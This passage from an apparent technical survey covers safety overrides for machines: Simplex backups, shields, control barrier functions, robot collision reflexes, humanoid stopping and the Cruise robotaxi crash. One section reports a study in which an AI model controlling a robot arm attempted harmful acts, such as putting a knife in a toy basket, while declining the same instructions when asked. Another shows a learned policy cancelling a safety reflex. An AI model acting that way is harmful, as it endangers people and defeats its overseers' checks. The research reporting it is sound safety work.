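A planner that runs out of time approaches a random choice between two options, so it should flee on no more than half of the trials where fleeing is wrong. A fixed defence can push that rate well above half. Sporrer and colleagues found a rate of about 3% at both 5 and 1.5 seconds. This is evidence against a blend of planning and reflex that gives flight much weight at 1.5 seconds, although with only 30 people the true rate could be several times higher. The result is consistent with either a fast planner or a later switch to reflex. People picked fruit more slowly behind the shield, which looks more like a blend, so different parts of the same defence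 may follow different rules.

A planner might have a default, such as "run if there is no time to think", which would look just like a switch from planning to reflex. Researchers could test for it by training people for many trials in a world where raising their hands always works and running never does. A learned default should change with this training, while an innate flight response should keep returning when time is short.

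To rule out plans made in advance, researchers would have to reveal the shield only after the panther had appeared. They would also need many trials from each person, because people with different thresholds can produce a smooth average even if each switches abruptly. Recordings of movement could help, because a switch should produce either normal fruit picking or full flight, while a blend of movement commands should also produce hesitant steps towards the shelter.

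The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience in Bonn, where Bach works, is combining virtual reality and motion capture with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can follow changes within milliseconds. This could show whether brain activity related to the shelter's value still precedes the movement when people have very little time. To show that this activity controls the movement, researchers would have to disrupt the activity and see whether people start to flee from a panther that can't hurt them.

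## Shields, safety filters and backup controllers

An engineer who knows how a machine moves can sometimes prove that an override will always act in time, starting from the distance or time the machine needs to escape danger. Nobody can prove that a mouse will reach its shelter, since its defences only had to work often enough for evolution to favour them.

### Stopping distance

Suppose the office fetch robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a wall. Its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second squared, and a command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the wheels. The robot therefore needs

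0.1 × v + v² / (2 × 4) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres

to stop, so the override must act by the time the wall is 0.7 metres away. At this speed, the robot's half-second trigger fires at one metre and leaves 30 centimetres to spare. But faster machines must start braking earlier, and above 3.2 metres per second the same trigger fires too late.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count a state as safe only if the machine can still avoid harm from there on. They give the example of a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid doing so.

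### Simplex and the recoverable states

The Simplex architecture has a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if a backup that starts there keeps the machine within its safety limits from then on. If the fetch robot's backup simply brakes as hard as it can, the recoverable states are those in which the wall is at least one stopping distance away.

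The decision module also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, a robot 0.85 metres from the wall is still recoverable, but by the next check it will be at 0.65 metres, which is too late. The module must therefore switch when the wall is closer than 0.9 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of a time step.

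Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that predicts the state the machine would reach one step after the policy's command. If that state is recoverable, the module lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because approved commands and the backup both lead to recoverable states. This argument doesn't depend on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof.

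These modules need a way to determine which states are recoverable. For a robot avoiding a wall, a formula is enough. For a more complicated machine, the module can simulate the backup manoeuvre before each decision and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

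Simulation also makes it possible to use a backup controller that nobody has proved safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the system checks each of the backup's plans as it runs. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

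The design's usefulness depends largely on the size of the recoverable region. If engineers can prove only that the robot stops within two metres, the backup will often interrupt harmless driving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adapts the region to the situation to reduce this dependence on its size.

### A shield built from a rule and a model

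*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute an override from rules that a braking formula can't express, such as "once the valve opens, keep it open for three seconds". The safety rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The method combines this rule with a simplified model that lists everything the environment might do next.

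One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The learned controller is meant to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between energy use and water level.

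The algorithm treats this as a game in which the environment picks the flows and the controller picks the valve position. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the flows. The shield then allows only actions that lead to another such state. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of the fastest inflow would take it from 94 litres to 100. It makes the controller open the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3.

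Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then break the rule. They tested shields on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, whereas the shielded car never crashed.

### Control barrier functions

A shield like this works with a list of states and actions. Wheel speeds and joint torques vary continuously, and for these engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter passes on the command u closest to the policy's proposal that doesn't let h fall too fast. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form:

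minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here x is the machine's state, f(x) is how it changes with no command, and B(x) is how a command changes it. The left side of the second line is the rate at which h changes. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts inside the region never leaves it.

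The distance to the wall would not work as h. Braking changes the robot's speed at once but its distance only later, so the condition would place no limit on the command. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a way to build h from a backup manoeuvre: imagine carrying out the manoeuvre from the current state, and let h be the smallest safety margin along the way. For a robot that brakes fully, the smallest margin is the gap left when it stops:

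h = s − v² / (2 × 4)

where s is the distance that will be left when the command takes effect. Ames, Xu and colleagues used the same expression for a car drifting sideways in its lane, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016).

The distance s shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/4. Putting this into the condition gives

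u ≤ 4 × (αh/v − 1)

The table shows this limit applied to robots that reach each distance at 2 metres per second and whose policy proposes to keep that speed. At that speed, h is the measured distance minus 0.7.

| Distance to the wall | h | Command with α = 2 | Command with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 1.0 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 1.2 m | 0.5 | Brake at 2 m/s² | Hold speed |
| 0.85 m | 0.15 | Brake at 3.4 m/s² | Brake at 1 m/s² |
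| 0.7 m | 0 | Brake at 4 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² |

A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large α makes it intervene later. With either value, the filter never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver as long as h is at least zero. This holds only because the formula for h includes the braking limit. In their 2016 work on cruise control, Ames and colleagues first used a simpler barrier that did not include the limit. The simulated car kept its distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking, so they built new barriers that accounted for the available force.

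### Replacing, projecting and masking

Simplex replaces the policy's command with the backup's, while a barrier function projects the policy's command onto the nearest safe one. A shield can instead mask unsafe actions before the policy selects one. Suppose the fetch robot is 0.85 metres from the wall, and its policy selects an action ten times a second and would now select holding the current speed.

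| Method | What the robot does | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Brakes at 4 m/s² | A backup controller |
| Projecting, with α = 10 | Brakes at 1 m/s² | Continuous commands and a barrier function |
| Masking | Brakes at 2 or 4 m/s², as the policy prefers | A policy that chooses from a list |

For masking, the list contains accelerating at 1 m/s², holding speed, and braking at 2 or 4 m/s². The first two would leave the robot unable to stop in time.

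Replacing the policy's action is the easiest method to add to a finished system, because the policy needs no information about the override. It is also the most abrupt method, and a robot near the edge of the safe region may switch rapidly between the policy and the backup, which wears out the motors. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs that avoid this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a clear path.

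Projection is smoother, but it chooses the safe command mathematically nearest to the policy's command, without considering the task. If the policy commands a robot to drive straight through a chair, the nearest safe command may stop it in front of the chair when a wide turn would have taken it round. Masking lets the policy use what it has learned to choose among the safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

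The two approaches to timing can be combined. Filters based on a precomputed safe set usually act only at the set's boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn such a set into a barrier function with one adjustable setting for how early the filter acts.

### The F-16's last-moment recovery

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the jet rolled its wings level and pulled up by itself. It came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

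Hobbs and colleagues tell this story to introduce the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The system follows the Simplex design, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. It has one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take during this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path plus a safety buffer meets the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and holds it until the jet is clear.

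The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. An override that acts early can therefore leave pilots without protection because they turn it off.

A 1995 study tested how late a recovery system must act to avoid interfering with pilots. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their anxiety. The researchers used these ratings to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. If the system waits until less time than that remains, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

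Because of the same priorities, the system deliberately does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The last condition matters because a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can also choose smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off.

The override needs no information about who or what is flying, so the same design could sit beneath a learned controller. In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed jet. Safety pilots on board could take over, serving as the backup that a fixed program had provided for a human pilot on the Arizona flight.

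### Where the guarantee fails

Every proof in this field shows that the machine stays safe if the model is right. On a wet floor, the fetch robot might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. If the override acted 0.7 metres from the wall, the robot would then hit the wall at 1.4 metres per second, even though the override worked as designed. A designer can assume the weaker braking from the start, but the robot must then begin to stop 1.2 metres from the wall even on a dry floor.

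The shield for the water tank has the same limit. It only has to work in environments that match the model, so when the algorithm solves its game, it counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

A correct model of the brakes doesn't help if the robot fails to detect the obstacle. If a person steps out from behind a cabinet half a metre ahead, a state that was recoverable according to the robot's measurements can suddenly become unrecoverable. The robot could avoid this by treating every blind corner as a possible obstacle, but it would then have to pass the cabinet at no more than about 1.6 metres per second, or more slowly if the person might walk towards it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design to perception, so that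 a simpler method can compensate for errors in a learned one. According to the paper, duplicate copies of a learned component tend to fail together.

Sometimes no safe command exists. At 0.6 metres and 2 metres per second, h is −0.1, and with α = 10 the formula requires braking at 6 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 4. This can also happen when two rules conflict, for example if a trolley follows so closely that braking for the wall would cause a collision from behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that designers of certain simple kinds of system can use to check in advance where the filter will always find a safe command.

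Outside those regions, the machine needs another rule, such as braking fully even when it can't avoid a collision. Full braking from 0.6 metres away would still cut the fetch robot's impact speed from 2 metres per second to 0.9. Uber's test car in Tempe had the opposite rule and slowed only gradually once it could no longer avoid the collision.

### Robot policies in 2026

Shields for learned robot arms have to work without an exact model of the scene. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to a vision-language-action policy without retraining the policy. The shield maps the scene with a depth camera, uses an image model to identify the objects the robot must touch for the task, and treats everything else as an obstacle. It then predicts the path of the gripper and anything it carries over the next few actions (five in the simulated tests). If an action would bring them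 too close to an obstacle, the shield allows only the actions before it. If the first action would do so, the arm backs away and the shield checks again.

The researchers trained a real robot arm to move a carrot with nothing in the way, then put an obstacle in its path. The arm completed all 20 trials without contact when it had the shield, and none of 20 when it didn't. The effect is large, but 20 successes in 20 trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 84%.

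They also ran 900 simulated episodes per condition, with more varied scenes.

| Policy | Episodes with a safety violation | Tasks completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 6.7% |
| Original with shield | 22.7% | 14.6% |
| Trained on safe demonstrations | 52.6% | 25.3% |
| Trained on safe demonstrations, with shield | 6.1% | 25.6% |

The last two rows show that the shield prevented most violations by the better policy but hardly helped it finish more tasks safely. The violation rate with the shield depended heavily on the policy, at 22.7% for one and 6.1% for the other. The shield therefore reduces risk but doesn't provide the guarantee of a Simplex proof, which would hold for any policy.

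Perception is a likely weak point. If the image model mistook a glass for part of the destination, the shield would let the robot touch it. Processing the camera images took 171 milliseconds on average, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 8.5 centimetres. In the simulated tests, the shield's margin around obstacles was only 6.7 centimetres, and most of that allowed for the robot's own movement.

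A shield of this sort can't recognise a harmful task that involves no collision. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm through a program that repeatedly prompted it for the next movement. The instructions were to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter, and a knife in a toy basket. The program's safety components limited only the speed and range of the movements.

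The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm handled the objects badly. Yet when Grover showed the model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 and named the danger each time. It agreed to all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison. During the trials, it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps.

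Grover proposes putting this question to the model before the first movement and stopping the robot if the answer is "no". This check would be an override with a learned trigger, and it would come with no proof of safety because it relies on the same model to detect the danger. The evidence covers one model and three obvious hazards, and the question itself steers the model towards safety. Grover tested the check on recorded images and only at the start of a task, so the safety of a child who reached into the basket halfway through would still depend on whatever checks the robot's movements.

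## When reflex and learned policy move the same body at once

A reflex can take over all the motors of a bench-mounted robot arm for as long as the danger lasts, because the arm can stop and hold still. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so it needs its learned policy for balance while a reflex pulls its hand or knee away from an obstacle. The policy and the reflex then drive the same joints at the same time, and the policy may undo what the reflex does.

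### Collision reflexes in robot arms

Engineers have built collision reflexes into robot arms for about twenty years. In *Collision detection and safe reaction with the DLR-III lightweight manipulator arm* (2006), De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues used an arm's own joint sensors to detect contact anywhere along it and to find a direction for the safe reaction. In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues tested several such reactions in collisions.

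Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) describe a recent version in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their program compares the position, speed and torque of each joint, and the force at the gripper, with set limits a thousand times a second. The arm has four states. In the normal state, the task controller drives it. If a measurement crosses a limit, the arm enters the reflex state and then waits for recovery. A person can start the recovery by pushing the arm with more than 10 newtons, and the task continues once the hazard has cleared.

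The designer chooses one of five responses beforehand.

| Reflex | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the pose it had when it detected the hazard |
| Admittance | Gives way in the direction of the push |
| Joint retraction | Turns its joints a short way to relieve the measured torques |
| Cartesian retraction | Moves the gripper 9 cm to relieve the contact force, without tilting what it holds |
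| Zero-G | Supports only its own weight, so that it no longer presses on anything |

All five reflexes interrupt the task while they run. The classification in *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, also allows for milder reflexes that only slow the arm along its planned path, or let it leave the path briefly and return. Designers can also combine responses. The Technical University of Munich's *IROS2022 collision experiment data* includes a manoeuvre in which the arm first gives way to the push and then stops.

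Only one controller may command a motor at a time. In standard open-source robot software, switching controllers took about 210 milliseconds on average, during which an arm moving at 0.26 metres per second would travel 5.5 centimetres. Škerlj and Haddadin prepared every controller in advance and cut the switching time to less than 0.1 milliseconds.

In 30 collisions with a rigid surface, the researchers' zero-G reflex relieved the force in 0.122 seconds on average. The first peak in force still went well above the 15 newtons that trigger the reflex. The researchers explain that feedback cannot lower this peak because it comes in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, when the arm's own mass determines the force. The reflex mainly helps by stopping the arm from continuing to crush whatever it has hit.

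### Which way to withdraw

In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered an arm with ten pressure-sensitive pads and compared three ways of pulling back. A "uniform" reflex turned four joints by the same amounts wherever someone touched the arm. A "location-dependent" reflex imitated human withdrawal, with the place and pressure of the touch determining which joints turned and how far. A "Cartesian" reflex moved the touched pad straight back from the contact.

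Fifteen people tried all three. The uniform reflex won the "felt safest" vote by seven, and people said its movement was easy to learn. A standard questionnaire on perceived safety showed almost no difference, so the preference is less certain than the vote suggests.

In some poses, both the uniform and the location-dependent reflex could move the touched pad towards the person. The Cartesian reflex relieved the contact most reliably because it always moved the pad away, but participants found it abrupt and felt safer with a different reflex.

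### Stopping a humanoid

Even an emergency stop takes skill on a humanoid. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to bring the 29-joint Unitree G1 to a standstill. The training let the robot take braking steps first and straighten up only once it had slowed down. In simulation, the policy started from 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement and stopped the robot safely in 96.4% of cases. The limit was around 2 to 3 metres per second, above which trying to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall.

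Two learned estimators therefore check whether a stop is still possible. One predicts the chance of success, and the other estimates danger from the robot's motion and posture. The stop goes ahead only if both checks have passed in each of the last five readings. Otherwise the motors switch to damping, which resists movement without holding a pose, so the robot sinks to the ground.

In a test, the estimators approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed and rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would have worked. On the recorded human movements, which were less like the training data, the two estimators together approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

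### The tactile reflex in ReflexArc

Wang and colleagues' ReflexArc system leaves the policy running during the reflex. Its G1 robot has pressure-sensing patches on the wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and tops of the feet. Each patch has 128 sensing points and sends 300 readings a second.

A dangerous contact becomes obvious only after two or three readings, or 7 to 10 milliseconds, which is too late. The trigger has to work on the first reading, while the robot's movement bends and shakes the patches. It detects a small cluster of points whose pressure rises together, because shaking spreads over the whole patch. Each point has a threshold based on its own noise during normal walking, so quieter points are more sensitive. Within 5 milliseconds of contact, the trigger outputs the location of the blow and the direction to withdraw.

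A solver then takes less than 4 milliseconds to calculate a new pose for the whole body. Let n be the direction away from the contact, Δp the movement of the struck point and Δc the movement of the robot's centre of mass. The solver measures the retreat as

n · (Δp − Δc)

The retreat is the distance the struck part moves back minus the distance the centre of mass moves back. If the hand moves back by 12 centimetres and the centre of mass by 1, the retreat is 11 centimetres. If the whole robot shifts back by 5 centimetres, the retreat is zero. This steers the solver towards moving the struck part instead of tipping the robot over.

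It also adds a cost for moving heavy parts of the body:

½ Δqᵀ M Δq

where Δq is the change in the 29 joint angles and M describes how the robot's mass resists that change. Turning the waist costs more than turning the wrist by the same angle. The solver leaves out the cost of moving the centre of mass straight up or down, because straightening the legs is a natural way to escape a blow to the knee. The pose must also keep the supporting feet in place, respect the joint limits and avoid collisions between body parts.

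The movement varies from blow to blow, but a fixed rule produces it, so this still counts as a reflex layer. The command reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds of contact, without waiting for the policy.

To test the 20-millisecond delay described earlier, Wang and colleagues had the robot swing its arm down onto a box fitted with a force sensor.

| Measure | No added delay | 20 ms added |
|---|---|---|
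| First force peak | 14.25 N | 21.64 N |
| Impulse | 0.1225 Ns | 0.2632 Ns |

The delay is the longest wait for the policy's next update. The average wait would be 10 milliseconds plus the policy's computing time, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

The lower first peak seems to contradict Škerlj and Haddadin, who hold that no reflex can reduce it. Softness probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a compliant layer can delay the peak until a few tens of milliseconds after contact, which gives the reflex time to act. When a stiff arm hits a rigid surface, the peak passes before the motors can respond.

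### How a tracking policy cancels a reflex

ReflexArc's policy learned to copy recorded human movements, and its reward falls when the joints depart from the recording. Engineers usually also train such policies with random disturbances, so that the policies learn to return to the intended movement after a push. A reflex causes the kind of sudden departure that this training teaches the policy to correct.

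Suppose the recording has the elbow at 50 degrees and the reflex bends it to 70. In this made-up example, the policy commands the recorded angle minus half of any error it observes.

| | Angle the policy receives | Policy's command | Reflex adds | Motors' target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70° | 40° | 20° | 60° |
| Reflex subtracted from input | 50° | 50° | 20° | 70° |

In the first row, the policy has undone half of the withdrawal, even though the reflex still has direct access to the motors. A tracking policy can weaken a reflex without changing its priority, whereas in Montes-Gonzalez's experiment evolution changed the priority of the reflexes.

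The second row is the remedy that Wang and colleagues adopted. With s as the robot's sensed state and π as the policy, the two steps are

s̃ = s − Δq

motor command = π(s̃) + Δq

Subtracting Δq from the sensed joint angles hides the reflex from the policy, and adding it back preserves the movement. This isn't quite enough, because the withdrawal also changes how the rest of the body moves, and the policy can learn to compensate through those effects. The training therefore includes a penalty:

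−‖π(s̃) − π(s⁻)‖²

Here s⁻ is the state the robot would have reached without the reflex. The penalty grows as the policy's command departs from the one it would have given in that state. Used alone, the penalty could be dangerous, because a robot that has just jerked its arm back may need to correct its balance. The policy therefore also trains in simulations where reflexes occur and it has to stay upright.

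### Testing the remedy

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. Their compensation score is positive when the policy opposes the reflex and negative when it reinforces it. They averaged the withdrawal distance from 0.2 to 1 second after contact and added up the force over the first 100 milliseconds.

| Version | Compensation score | Sustained withdrawal | Impulse | Survival | Hit the obstacle again |
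|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.1 | 11.06 cm | 3.42 Ns | 99.2% | 59.4% |
| Without the remedy | 29.7 | 6.74 cm | 4.22 Ns | 99.2% | 58.3% |
| Without reflexes in training | 25.0 | 5.65 cm | 4.34 Ns | 82.0% | 90.9% |
| Without a learned retreat | −8.7 | 7.03 cm | 3.63 Ns | 77.3% | 88.0% |

The compensation score changed sign, which is direct evidence that the policy was cancelling the reflex and that the remedy stopped it. Without the remedy, the robot survived just as often and hit the obstacle again about as often, so an engineer who tracked only survival and repeat collisions would have missed the problem.

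The withdrawal distance is weaker evidence because it was also short in the version without a learned retreat, whose policy did not oppose the reflex. Part of the 11.06 centimetres may therefore come from the robot starting to step away. The impulse separates the two effects better because it covers only the first 100 milliseconds. It rose by 23% without the remedy but by only 6% without the learned retreat.

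The reflex changes the robot's pose, which can pull back a hand but can't move the robot away from a table. The learned policy then walks the robot away over the next few seconds. An added reward for resembling recorded human steps keeps the robot from twisting or dragging its feet. The researchers also reversed the direction of the retreat, training the robot to respond to a blow on the foot by stepping over a threshold or onto a step, without vision. The policy never managed either task when they removed the reward for human-like steps.

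The researchers also tried the reflex on a large general-purpose tracking policy without retraining it, by adding Δq to the movement it was copying. The robot withdrew, but much more slowly, because the signal had to pass through the policy, which had learned to move smoothly and so spread the sudden change over time. This is an easy way to add a reflex to an existing robot, but it gives up much of the speed that justified the reflex. Either version leaves the robot unprotected wherever it has no patches.

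### Learned evasion and a blended handoff

REBot, the four-legged robot that Xu and colleagues trained to evade fast objects, avoided 65% of simulated obstacles when it had 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to react. The better of two earlier methods avoided 11%. With less than 0.5 seconds, REBot avoided only 5%. Its "reflex" therefore works on a much longer timescale than ReflexArc's, and it acts before contact instead of after.

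Learning also doesn't guarantee a flexible response. During training, REBot tended to settle on one evasive movement for every obstacle, so the researchers added a reward for variety.

In *UEREBot*, Xu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave such a robot a goal to reach. One learned policy follows a path to the goal, and another evades fast obstacles. Each outputs a proposed velocity for the body, and a third learned component combines the two velocities according to a threat score, which rises as an obstacle gets closer or approaches faster. A separate controller then moves the legs.

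Blending opposite commands can be dangerous. If one policy proposes 1 metre per second forwards and the other 1 metre per second backwards, the average leaves the robot standing in front of the ball. Part of the reward for the blending component discourages this:

(1 − g) × exp(−α‖u − u_nav‖²) + g × exp(−α‖u − u_reflex‖²)

Here u is the combined command, u_nav and u_reflex are the two proposals, α sets how quickly the reward falls with distance from each, and g rises from 0 to 1 with the threat. Suppose g = 0.5 and α = 1. If the proposals differ by 1 metre per second, the reward is 0.78 at the midpoint and 0.68 at either proposal, so the midpoint is better. If they differ by 2 metres per second, the reward is 0.37 at the midpoint and 0.51 at either proposal, so picking one is better. Other parts of the reward make the change from compromising to picking one gradual.

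The researchers added a fixed control barrier function as a final check with hard limits, because the learned parts are trained only for high reward. They tested the system in simulation with uneven ground, furniture and flying balls.

| Version | Avoided moving obstacles | Reached goal without hitting fixed ones | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81% | 80% | 74% |
| Abrupt switch instead of blend | 71% | 74% | 63% |
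| Without the barrier function | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Without predicting obstacle motion | 75% | 78% | 69% |

The best of three earlier methods did both in 54% of runs. Abrupt switching caused the largest loss, and some robots fell during the switch. Removing the barrier function mainly led to collisions with fixed obstacles, because the evasion policy leapt into them. So the fixed layer was protecting the robot from its own learned reflex. The results varied by 5 to 7 percentage points between runs, so the effect of the barrier function is less certain than that of switching.

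In 200 trials on a real robot, Xu and colleagues recorded 70% avoidance and 64% overall success. The barrier function could not guarantee safety there because it relied on estimated obstacle positions and on the legs following its velocity commands.

In *Bresa* (2025), the component that evaluates safety is learned too. It runs more often than the task policy and corrects the robot at a lower level of control.

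### What a learned protective layer gains and loses

When a humanoid can no longer avoid falling, its walking policy is of little further use. SafeFall, a system by Meng and colleagues, therefore gives a learned protective policy control of the whole body, which avoids the conflict that ReflexArc has to resolve.

The protective policy learned movements that a designer might not have thought of. It braces with the elbows, flips the hands up out of the way and sometimes turns the waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do. Its reward penalizes a blow to the head or hands 1,000 times as heavily as one to the shins. In simulation, the head or hands were hit in 0.7% of falls, compared with 56% under damping.

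SafeFall reduced peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a walking policy that kept running during the fall. Damping is a fairer baseline for testing whether the protective layer needs to be learned, and compared with damping the reduction was still 59%. On a real robot, SafeFall's peak impulse was 22.1% lower than with damping.

Its learned trigger misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls and gave 0.41 seconds' warning on average. At 50 readings a second, that error rate would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly and one reading were enough to trigger the policy. The true interval in ordinary walking is probably much longer, because errors tend to cluster and the test data came from walking that researchers had deliberately disturbed. In push tests on the real robot, the trigger raised no false alarms. Training it to recognise falls earlier increased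 the average warning to 0.70 seconds but raised the error rate to 0.16%.

Meng and colleagues had to retrain the trigger when they changed the walking controller, because the new gait looked different. The protective policy worked without retraining and halved the contact force compared with damping. Training the policy had taken 280 hours on graphics processors. It works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, not on stairs, where falls often do the most damage.

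The stopping system of Long and colleagues bases its trigger only on the robot's physical state, so the trigger isn't tied to one controller. Its performance still depends on which states were in its training data. A version trained on walking worked well on other movements, with falls in 1.3% of stops, but the robot fell in 8% of stops from walking when the system had been trained on those other movements. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the good stops, each of the system's estimators also accepted nearly half of the bad ones.

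## What a fixed override costs

A fixed override can do harm even when it triggers at the right moment, because its response may suit a different emergency. It can also be so persistent that a mistake is hard for the pilot or policy above it to undo. Its safety margins slow the agent down in normal conditions, and it keeps the agent away from some places, so the agent can't learn that they are safe. The false alarms discussed earlier add to all of these problems.

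### The right alarm and the wrong response

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

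| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
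| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the taxi to a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Braking immediately when the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided the impact, so the emergency response was also late. But the dragging began after the taxi had correctly detected a collision and stopped. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the taxi diagnosed a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the map did not show that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

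The diagnosis was wrong because the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had a poor view of the area close to the car. According to a passage from Exponent quoted on The Autopian, the relevant sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the taxi was working as designed.

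Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, since a stationary car can cause another crash. But if driving on with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, moving is the better choice only when the software is more than 99.9% sure that nobody is there. A diagnosis based on a glimpse of one leg could hardly justify that confidence.

Engineers call the stopped state that an automated car tries to reach when it can't continue a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. The taxi had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a supposedly better stopping place. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

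A separate check on wheel slip stopped the taxi, although nobody had designed it to detect a trapped person. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. In the recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, the company said the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, calls this the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in over five million miles. The case shows how much harm a fixed response can do when its trigger can't distinguish between two emergencies that need opposite actions. Because the event was rare, it doesn't show that pulling over was a bad rule on average.

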